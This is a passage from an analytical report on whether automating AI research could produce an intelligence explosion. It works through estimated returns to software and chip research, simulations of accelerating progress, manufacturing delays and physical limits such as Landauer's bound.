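Still, the final figure depends on several judgements. It would be 0.6 without the doubling for more capable systems, and about 2.1 without the factor of 9/16. The paper allows for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of its median to three times the median. It treats equal proportional changes within that range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above one. Its "probably (~60%)" for accelerating progress therefore follows from the chosen range.

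They also tried counting only the cost of running AI systems, which avoids having to value new abilities. That gave an r of about 1 to 2.

### Efficiency at leading AI companies

The number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on running costs, not training costs. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to an estimate of how fast running costs have fallen and divides the other half among three estimates based on training:

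- The cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is a rate of 1.17.
- The computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a rate of 0.99.
- The computing needed to train an image classifier halved every 9 months, a rate of 0.92.
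- Improvements that help equally at every scale of computing made language-model training only 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a rate of 0.09.

The weighted average is 0.92, which happens to equal the vision estimate. The next table puts Tadepalli's result beside the others.

| Source | Output | Research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | playing strength, as equivalent computing | tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
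| Erdil and colleagues, vision | training efficiency | authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | training efficiency | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | training efficiency | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | all software progress | mainly numbers of researchers | none given | 1–4 (0.5–2 with fixed computing) |
| Forethought, August 2025 | all software progress | numbers of researchers, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
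| Tadepalli | mainly running efficiency | company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because those for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, the other vision and language-model ranges are 90% intervals, and Forethought's ranges are based on judgement.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as better software. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it. Forethought infers from research on optimal model size that a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises running efficiency two- to fourfold. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency could therefore correspond to an r as low as 0.7 for running efficiency.

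Prices are also a poor measure of software progress. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level. But those falls partly reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing and a shift of computing from running models to training them.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Language-model researchers use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which help information pass through a deep network and came from image recognition. A count of language-model papers leaves out that work, and a count of company staff leaves out university researchers. If the omitted effort grows more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimate.

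The table shows how much this matters by dividing each of Tadepalli's four efficiency rates by each of three measures of research effort that Tadepalli also reports. The middle column uses the measure Tadepalli chose.

| Efficiency measure | Research and engineering staff across the sector (up 23% a year) | Staff at leading companies (0.86 a year) | Staff and experiment computing at leading companies (1.15 a year) |
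|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 5.7 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Language-model training | 4.8 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Vision training | 4.4 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Improvements that help at every scale | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

None of these columns is obviously right. Leading companies build on work done across the sector, but much of that work has little to do with frontier models. The data also cover different periods. Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022, the running-cost estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012.

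Headcounts also don't measure changes in researchers' productivity. If rapid hiring had lowered average productivity by 10% a year, effort would have grown more slowly than staff, and Tadepalli's estimate of r would be 1.22. If AI tools had doubled everyone's productivity over three years, effort would have grown faster than staff, and r would be 0.84.

Finally, all of these figures are for human researchers. AI researchers might duplicate more of each other's work than people do, or coordinate better. Either would change λ, and therefore r, but the change would not appear in data from before automation.

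### A small change can reverse the result

Tadepalli's central estimate of r is just above the threshold of one. It would equal one if efficiency grew at 0.86 a year instead of 0.92. So if growth in computing, rather than researchers' work, caused more than about 6.5% of the efficiency gains, the returns to researchers alone would be below one.

Computing is unlikely to have contributed so little, since Tadepalli reports that it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If labour and computing have an elasticity of substitution of 1 and computing has a weight of two-thirds, progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips only if r is above 3. Even Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models is well below that. It would be enough only if AI labour could replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 1 implies.

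The choice of weights alone can also change whether r is above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. If Tadepalli had weighted the four efficiency estimates equally, r would be 0.92. Leaving out the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would give 1.26.

That lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, including a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefits depend on scale. In the software-only case, the stock of chips is fixed, so developers could not keep increasing the scale of training to get more out of such changes.

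Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

Here T is the computing used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, only more computing raises it, so AI researchers could make no further progress with the chips they had, however good they became at inventing algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this conclusion. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their computing to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as many university researchers already do. Past data cannot show how successful that search would be.

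### What the 49% result means

Tadepalli's simulation tests both conditions from the previous section, one for efficiency and one for capability. The efficiency condition requires a ratio above one, and it is met because the ratio of 0.92 to 0.86 is about 1.07.

The capability estimate starts with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, and the length that the best models complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

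The 60% is based on a trend that Tadepalli fits to only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample, the ones that took people more than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4.

To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli chose a range for each of six inputs and drew 200,000 combinations at random. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only the capability condition held, so the unmet efficiency condition prevented an explosion. In 7%, only the efficiency condition held, and in the remaining 7%, neither did.

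Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how the rate interacts with the other inputs, so removing it would require knowing all six.

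Tadepalli explicitly warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software explosion, because the ranges are meant to span the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise probability. Other reasonable choices would change the figure considerably. With equal weights on the four efficiency estimates, the efficiency condition would hold in about 42% of draws instead of 56%. Without the lowest estimate, it would hold in about 70%.

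The draws also vary only the model's inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If experiments turn out to be a severe bottleneck, an explosion could be very unlikely even though half the draws produce one. If AI systems soon take over all research, the simulation could underestimate the chance of an explosion.

### How fast and how far

Forethought's simulation asks how much progress would follow full automation. It has four main inputs:

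- **Initial speed-up:** software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research:** r starts between 0.4 and 3.6.
- **Room for improvement:** software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches a ceiling.
- **Parallel labour:** doubling the number of researchers at one time doubles the pace between 0.15 and 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3.

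The initial speed-up assumes that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested that this would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast. The paper uses a lower median to be conservative.

Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. A higher r makes progress accelerate more sharply and for longer. A more distant ceiling also prolongs the acceleration and lets software reach a higher level.

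In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates only over the first 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. If r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for a sixth of the distance, which is less than two years' worth of progress if the ceiling is 11 years' worth of progress away. In that case, the pace peaks at no more than about a third above its initial level. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for 58% of the distance.

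The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in a single year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years' worth. It assumes that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

The next table compares these results with what the initial speed-up would produce alone, if the pace never changed and there were no ceiling.

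| Amount of progress | Time allowed | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the returns to research (r) make little difference to the totals, because draws in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows or hits the ceiling. The one-year forecasts therefore depend mostly on the initial speed-up. The value of r matters much more for the most extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in four months.

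In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the median r is 1.7 and the ceiling is about three years further away, which raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%. Adding time to retrain models changes the results by one or two percentage points.

The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that training the first fully automated researchers will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. It adds a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for ways of learning more efficiently than people do, and acknowledges that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

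### A test for partly automated research

Cunningham and colleagues use a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require AI systems to do all the research. Research productivity must rise by 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they estimate that it actually rises by about 9%.

The 15% comes from two other estimates. The first is that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second is that r is one, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At r = 1, a doubling of efficiency must double research effort for progress to sustain itself. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling is an increase in research effort of about 15% per point.

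The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from about the same time as Opus 4.8, made them roughly four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no effect on productivity, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

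Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Total research effort also rises proportionally less than engineering productivity, because research needs computing as well as labour.

Other adjustments go in the opposite direction. By one estimate, AI software as a whole improves by a factor of ten a year instead of three. With the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough.

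The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain is increasing. If the gain had risen in a straight line from zero, it would have reached about 17% per point by the end of the period, which is above the threshold. The same calculation gives about 9% if it starts from a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, and that does not exceed the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. This is reasonable for the period they studied, but the margin is too small to assume the same of later models.

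### Experiments that could narrow the range

Experiments could separate causes that are mixed together in past data. The randomised trials of research labour and computing described in the previous section would be the most useful. If teams with more labour but the same computing made little extra progress, the higher estimates of r would be irrelevant to the software-only case.

A trial could also randomly assign researchers to successive AI models and measure how much they accomplish. This would directly measure the gain per point of capability, instead of relying on the self-reported fourfold gain. The trial should cover whole projects, since researchers who code faster may just spend the saved time waiting for experiments.

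Researchers could measure the efficiency of algorithms by training models with older and newer methods at several scales. If an improvement helps only in the largest runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will get less from further work of the same kind. Other experiments could change only the training data, to find out how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Researchers could also test how often an improvement that works in a small training run still works in a large one.

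In a small test of the returns to AI labour, METR compared how much people and AI agents sped up the training of NanoGPT per dollar spent. People's work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This suggests steeply diminishing returns to AI labour, although the agents' results come from a single run on one small model.

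Companies could help without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computing they use to train new models, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and how these change over time. There is no public data on how much companies spend on AI agents for research, although this may be the fastest-growing input.

Better data would probably rule out very high or very low values of r long before showing whether r exceeds one. The uncertainty in Tadepalli's efficiency rate corresponds to a standard error of about 40%. If r is really 1.07, researchers would need to reduce the error in r to about 3% to be confident that it exceeds one.

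## The hardware-only case

Some of the earliest equations for an intelligence explosion were about chips. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled what would happen if AI systems did the research behind Moore's law, the trend of chips getting exponentially better for the same money.

Ord gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the speed of chips doubles in two years. The AI researchers running on those chips are now twice as fast, so they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

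Solomonoff's own model also takes into account that someone has to buy the machines. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

growth rate of x = k · c

Here c is the size of the research community relative to the human computer science community, x is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Solomonoff set k so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, which was the pace at the time.

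In this model, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and the singularity comes after about 4.6 years. It comes after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

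Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

### How much each generation of chips must improve

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from a similar assumption, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the power of computers. He then decided this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But he found that a singularity still occurs under weaker assumptions than he had expected. Computing power need only grow as the square of knowledge, though if it grows in proportion to knowledge, progress is only exponential.

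Moravec assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. The two assumptions together produced a singularity, though neither would have done so alone.

A few years later, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that any exponent above one is enough, as in the Jones equation.

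Chip generations illustrate the same result. Suppose each generation needs the same amount of research and the first takes two years. If chips of the nth generation are n times as fast as the first, the waiting times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. If they are n² times as fast, the times add up to about 3.3 years. Ord notes that the dividing line is only slightly above n. Moore's law is far above that line. After 19 doublings, the 20th generation is about 524,000 times as fast as the first, while n² growth would make it only 400 times as fast.

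The weak point is the assumption that each generation needs the same amount of research. Hal Finney objected in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list discussion of Moravec's equations, that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Solomonoff's assumptions correspond to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the Jones equation, which makes r infinite.

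### Measuring the returns to chip research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) has the best-known data on how much harder chip research has become. It measures progress by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of 35% a year. It measures research effort by adding up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers.

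Research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, so doubling the number of transistors took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

The returns were still exceptionally high. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. Dividing the transistor doublings by the research doublings gives an r of about 5. Davidson's 2023 report gives a similar figure.

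Bloom and colleagues express the same result as a β of 0.2, assuming that λ is 1. Semiconductors have the lowest β of any field where they estimate it and find that research is getting harder. β is 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and above 6 for some crops. Chip research became less productive mainly because the industry did so much more of it, which demand for better chips made worthwhile.

Adding this β, which reflects how fast difficulty rose in the past, to the simplified version of Solomonoff's model delays the singularity slightly but doesn't prevent it. Each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, so the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of four. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 5, it would come after 8.3 years.

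### How far the estimate can be trusted

The answer depends partly on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with several definitions of research effort. The last column of the table shows 35% divided by the growth of effort under each definition.

| What counts as chip research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
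| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least informative. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so much of the later growth came from Intel's rising share of the industry. Even so, r is well above one.

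The measure of progress is a bigger concern. A model of AI research has to account for how much computation a dollar buys, and transistor counts are only a rough guide to that. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the cost per transistor roughly followed Moore's law from 2004 until about 2012 and then levelled off. Today's largest AI systems have far more computing capacity than their predecessors, but they are also extremely expensive and use about ten times as much power as systems from a few years ago. Computation per dollar or per joule has therefore grown more slowly than computation per machine.

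Transistor counts also don't measure some hardware improvements. Stanford University reports that specialised hardware is now the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt, and that Nvidia credits its own optimisations with a thousandfold cut in the energy needed for a computation. Designers can achieve such gains without making transistors smaller or cheaper.

Despite these problems, r was probably above one for the period as a whole. For r to be below one, hardware quality would have to have grown by less than 6.8% a year, doubling only about once a decade. But an average over 43 years is weak evidence about current returns. If progress per dollar has slowed sharply since 2012 while research effort has kept growing, the current r could be much lower than 5.

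Bloom and colleagues measure spending, including spending on laboratory equipment and materials, but in the hardware-only case AI increases only the amount of thinking. Forethought assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. Doubling the thinking while the other inputs stay the same then raises research effort by 52% rather than 100%, so r falls from 5 to 3.

Forethought then raises r to about 6, because better chips let a developer train a more capable AI researcher with the same methods, as well as run more copies of the existing one. It next lowers the estimate to about 4, because the easiest improvements have already been made. It would go somewhat lower to give weight to experts who think the current way of making chips is nearing its limits, but it still expects r to be comfortably above one.

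The increase from 3 to 6 is the least certain of these steps, and it isn't needed to reach the threshold. Without it, the same reduction for lost easy improvements would leave r at 2.

Chip research has also borrowed from other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this doesn't threaten their conclusion, because outside help would make chip research look more productive over time and they find the opposite. But it does affect r. If a third of the improvement in chips came from research they didn't count, the counted research would have an r of about 3.4 instead of 5.1. In a hardware-only loop, AI systems would then need to do some of that outside research too, or improve chips without it.

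Bringing r down to about one takes several pessimistic choices at once. Using the Intel figure, counting only the 60% share for thinking, leaving out the gain from more capable models, and then reducing the result by a third gives an r of about 1.03. Much smaller changes move the software estimates across the threshold. For hardware, the main doubt is whether past returns still apply.

### What stays fixed

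The hardware-only case holds software and spending constant, but the number of chips can change. A better factory process might halve the price of a chip, so the same budget buys twice as many, or a better design might double what each chip can do at the same price. Either change doubles the computation the budget buys, and both count as improvements in hardware quality.

Developers with more computing power can still train a larger model using the old methods, so Forethought could include that benefit.

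Better chips still add to research effort only as developers install them, so the faster chips improve, the further the installed stock falls behind the newest ones. If a developer spends the same amount on chips every year and each chip lasts five years, the average installed chip delivers a little under half as much computation per dollar as the newest chips when computation per dollar doubles every two years, and only about a seventh as much when it doubles every six months.

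Throwing out old chips sooner would not solve this, because it would not increase the budget for new ones. It would help only if the old chips were using electricity or space that the new ones needed.

Gradual purchases do not move the threshold, however. If we combine Solomonoff's first equation with the Jones equation, the stock of computing grows as

dc/dt ∝ c^((1+λ)/(1+β))

once c is large. The exponent is above one exactly when λ is larger than β, so the condition is still r > 1. The acceleration is just weaker than it would be if every chip improved at the moment of each discovery.

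### Better chips and more chips

Forethought separates two feedback loops that people often combine under the word "hardware". In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes chipmaking equipment). In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chips and chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own.

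| Loop | Forethought's view of r | Probability of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

The hardware-only singularity corresponds to the middle row. Chip production would need a growing supply of factories, machines and materials, so spending would have to grow.

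The case for the production loop doesn't depend on chip research. If robots can do every job involved in building chips, factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which already makes r equal to one. Any improvement in the robots then raises r above one, while scarce raw materials would lower it. Forethought expects innovation to make up for scarcity, as it has in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu, among others, have made the same argument about explosive growth in a fully automated economy.

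These probabilities come from a research note that Forethought describes as rough. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which Forethought says would lower the probabilities. They also concern only whether progress would speed up, not how fast it would be.

The 80% figure in particular depends on robots that can build and maintain some of the most complex factories in the world, and such robots do not exist yet. Improving chip technology instead requires AI systems that can do desk work. The production loop is therefore likely to start last, even though Forethought considers it the most likely to accelerate once it has started.

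### Why the loop with higher returns is slower

In theory, the hardware loop should be faster than the software loop. Suppose r is 4, λ is 0.6 and hardware quality initially grows by 35% a year. If every improvement reached the AI researchers immediately, the singularity would come after 6.3 years. In the earlier software example, with r = 1.2, it came after 14.4 years, even though software initially improved about twice as fast.

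Delays reverse this order. Suppose each hardware improvement takes three years to get from discovery to working chips in a data centre, and research effort stays constant until the first of those chips arrives.

| | Hardware, no delay | Hardware, three-year delay | Steady growth at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality after 6 years | 630 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| After 9 years | singularity already passed | 45 times | 23 times |

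After six years, the delayed loop is still hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, and after nine years its pace has doubled. In the software example, by contrast, efficiency rises more than 200-fold in the first six years.

The delay also limits the pace in the long run. A fixed delay leads to double-exponential growth rather than a true singularity (see the section on generation time). With an r of 4 and a three-year delay, the logarithm of hardware quality eventually doubles every 18 months. With an r of 1.2 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of software efficiency doubles about every 11 months. The hardware delay would have to fall below 23 months for the hardware loop to overtake the software loop.

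The three-year delay is only an illustration, and the true delay depends on the kind of improvement. A new chip design for an existing manufacturing process can be made in existing plants, while a new process may need new machines or a new plant. Stanford University describes chip design as mainly intellectual work and fabrication as mainly physical, and notes that a fabrication plant can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

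Few companies can build and run such plants. TSMC accounted for 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford University. The most advanced plants also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML is the only company that sells them, and it can't make many more until its suppliers of mirrors, lasers and other precision parts expand too.

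Once a plant is running, engineers still have to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps or more, and a small change in one step may cause a defect many steps later. Engineers find many of these problems only by processing real wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. A wafer can take months to pass through the plant, so each round of testing is slow.

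### How much could AI speed this up?

AI would probably shorten these delays only a little at first. Concrete has to harden, machines have to run for weeks before some faults appear, and wafers have to go through every step in order. Modern plants are already highly automated, so robots would replace few production-line workers. Simulation can't fully replace test wafers as long as nobody understands all the ways the steps interact.

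Suppose a new generation of chips takes three years, and one year of that is design and analysis. If AI eliminated that year, the cycle would still take two years, and progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

In the Jones equation, this argument means that λ is low for hardware. Returns can still be high in the long run, but progress responds very weakly to extra research effort in the short run. If λ were 0.2, ten times as much effort would raise the pace of progress by 58%, and a hundred times as much would multiply it by about 2.5. With r still at 4 and no delay, the singularity in the example above would come after 19 years instead of 6.3.

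But a fixed cycle length doesn't limit how much each cycle achieves. If AI researchers could find enough improvements to quadruple quality in each two-year cycle instead of doubling it, progress would be twice as fast with no change in the physical steps. A large plant also processes many wafers at once, so with better planning, researchers could vary the conditions from one wafer to the next and learn more from each run. With better analysis, they could trace defects to their causes sooner.

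AI systems could also focus on improvements that avoid the slowest steps, such as chip designs that existing plants can make. These would reach data centres much sooner than a new kind of lithography. The energy savings that Nvidia reports suggest that better designs can achieve a great deal, although some of those savings came from newer manufacturing processes. Further design work would probably yield less over time, as AI systems found the best designs for a given process.

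The argument from physical delays is most convincing for the first few years after automation. Over a decade or two, AI systems could redesign the plants and the machines inside them, and capable robots could build both. It is hard to say how much faster these factories would be, because nobody has tried to design a chip plant with almost unlimited engineering labour.

### AI in chip design today

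AI already helps design chips. Google reported in 2021 that a system trained by trial and error could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google said the results were at least as good as its engineers' layouts in power use, speed and area, and it has used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers later found that conventional software often did better. Google replied that those researchers had not trained the system properly before testing it.

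Nvidia reported in 2022 that AI had designed a circuit for adding two numbers that was 25% smaller than one from commercial design software and just as fast. Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, simplified a circuit for multiplying matrices, and engineers included the change in a forthcoming Google chip.

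These gains are real but apply to small parts of a chip or to single stages of its design. Making a circuit 25% smaller saves only 2.5% of the chip's area if such circuits take up a tenth of it. Completing a layout in hours instead of months speeds up the design only if nothing else holds it up in the meantime. A better measure for the hardware loop would be how much AI shortens the time from the start of a chip's design to its first use in a data centre.

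## How physical limits cut a hardware singularity short

The equations for the hardware-only case put no upper limit on chip quality. If the returns to chip research are about 5, as past data suggest, quality goes to infinity within a few years. Real chips have several limits, and the lowest may not be far away. Today's transistor technology can probably improve by about another 200-fold in computation per joule. The thermodynamic limit, set by the minimum energy needed to erase information, is much higher, and some designs could in principle avoid even that.

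### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what it held. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy has to rise by at least as much somewhere else, so the cell must give off heat. The minimum for each bit is

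k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Cooling a chip lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but on Earth the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit could release a hundredth as much heat as at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator, however, would use 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to a room-temperature environment.

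Today's chips are far from this bound. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the best current logic gates typically give off about 100,000 times the minimum heat. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

A useful calculation also takes many erasures. If multiplying two 4-bit numbers switches 300 transistors, and each switch erases one bit, Landauer's bound allows about 1.2 × 10^18 such operations per joule. The newest AI chips perform a little under 2 × 10^13 per joule, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of roughly 70,000 before reaching the bound.

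### The limits of today's transistors

Conventional chips will run into other limits first. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the standard transistor technology, CMOS, could become. In their model, an operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = N · Q + N · C · L · V²

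- N is the number of transistors that switch, between 30 and 3,000 for a 4-bit operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at once, but real chips also need control logic.
- Q is the energy lost per switch, between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. Even the lowest value is about ten times Landauer's bound, because a bit stored with less energy would be unreliable.
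- C is the capacitance of the wires per metre. It has barely changed in more than a decade, and the model allows at most a tenfold reduction.
- L is the length of wire charged per switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 today.
- V is the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Putting the middle of every range into the formula gives about twice as much. They assumed that the energy needed rises with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. But one standard deviation is a factor of five, so the gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

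The gap has not closed much since then. The next table repeats the comparison for Rubin, the 2026 chip, using Nvidia's published speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the chip's power draw at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts.

| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | Ceiling | Gain still possible |
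|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130–170 times |
| 8-bit | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120–155 times |
| 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240–310 times |

The gap is widest for 4-bit operations because Rubin is only about 9 times as fast with 4 bits as with 16, while the squared relationship implies 16 times. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation with 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast with 16. Chip designers are therefore getting much of their progress from using fewer bits, and they can't keep halving the number of bits for long.

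A 200-fold gain is still a reasonable rough estimate of how much more energy-efficient AI hardware can become. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, ordinary progress would achieve the full 200-fold gain in about 16 years.

Computation per dollar has a higher ceiling because electricity is a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity it uses in five years at about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computation per dollar would rise 11-fold. If they also became 207 times as efficient, it would rise about 2,300-fold. Cheaper electricity would raise this ceiling further.

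### The energy to run the chips

With a fixed budget, energy matters mainly through its price. If spending on chips grows, the total supply could become a limit too.

That limit is distant. Sharma reports that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 0.24% of humanity's total energy use, and that the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 945 by 2030. Devoting all of the world's energy to data centres would multiply their supply by about 425. With chips 200 times as efficient, total computation could rise about 85,000-fold. Capturing the sunlight that reaches Earth would multiply it by another 500.

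Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not currently limit computing. This is true of the total energy supply, but developers also need power stations, grid connections and buildings. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

Even expanding into space could not supply unlimited energy in a finite time. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10^26 watts. Beyond the solar system, as Ord points out, growth would be slow, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time.

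### Reversible, optical and other kinds of computing

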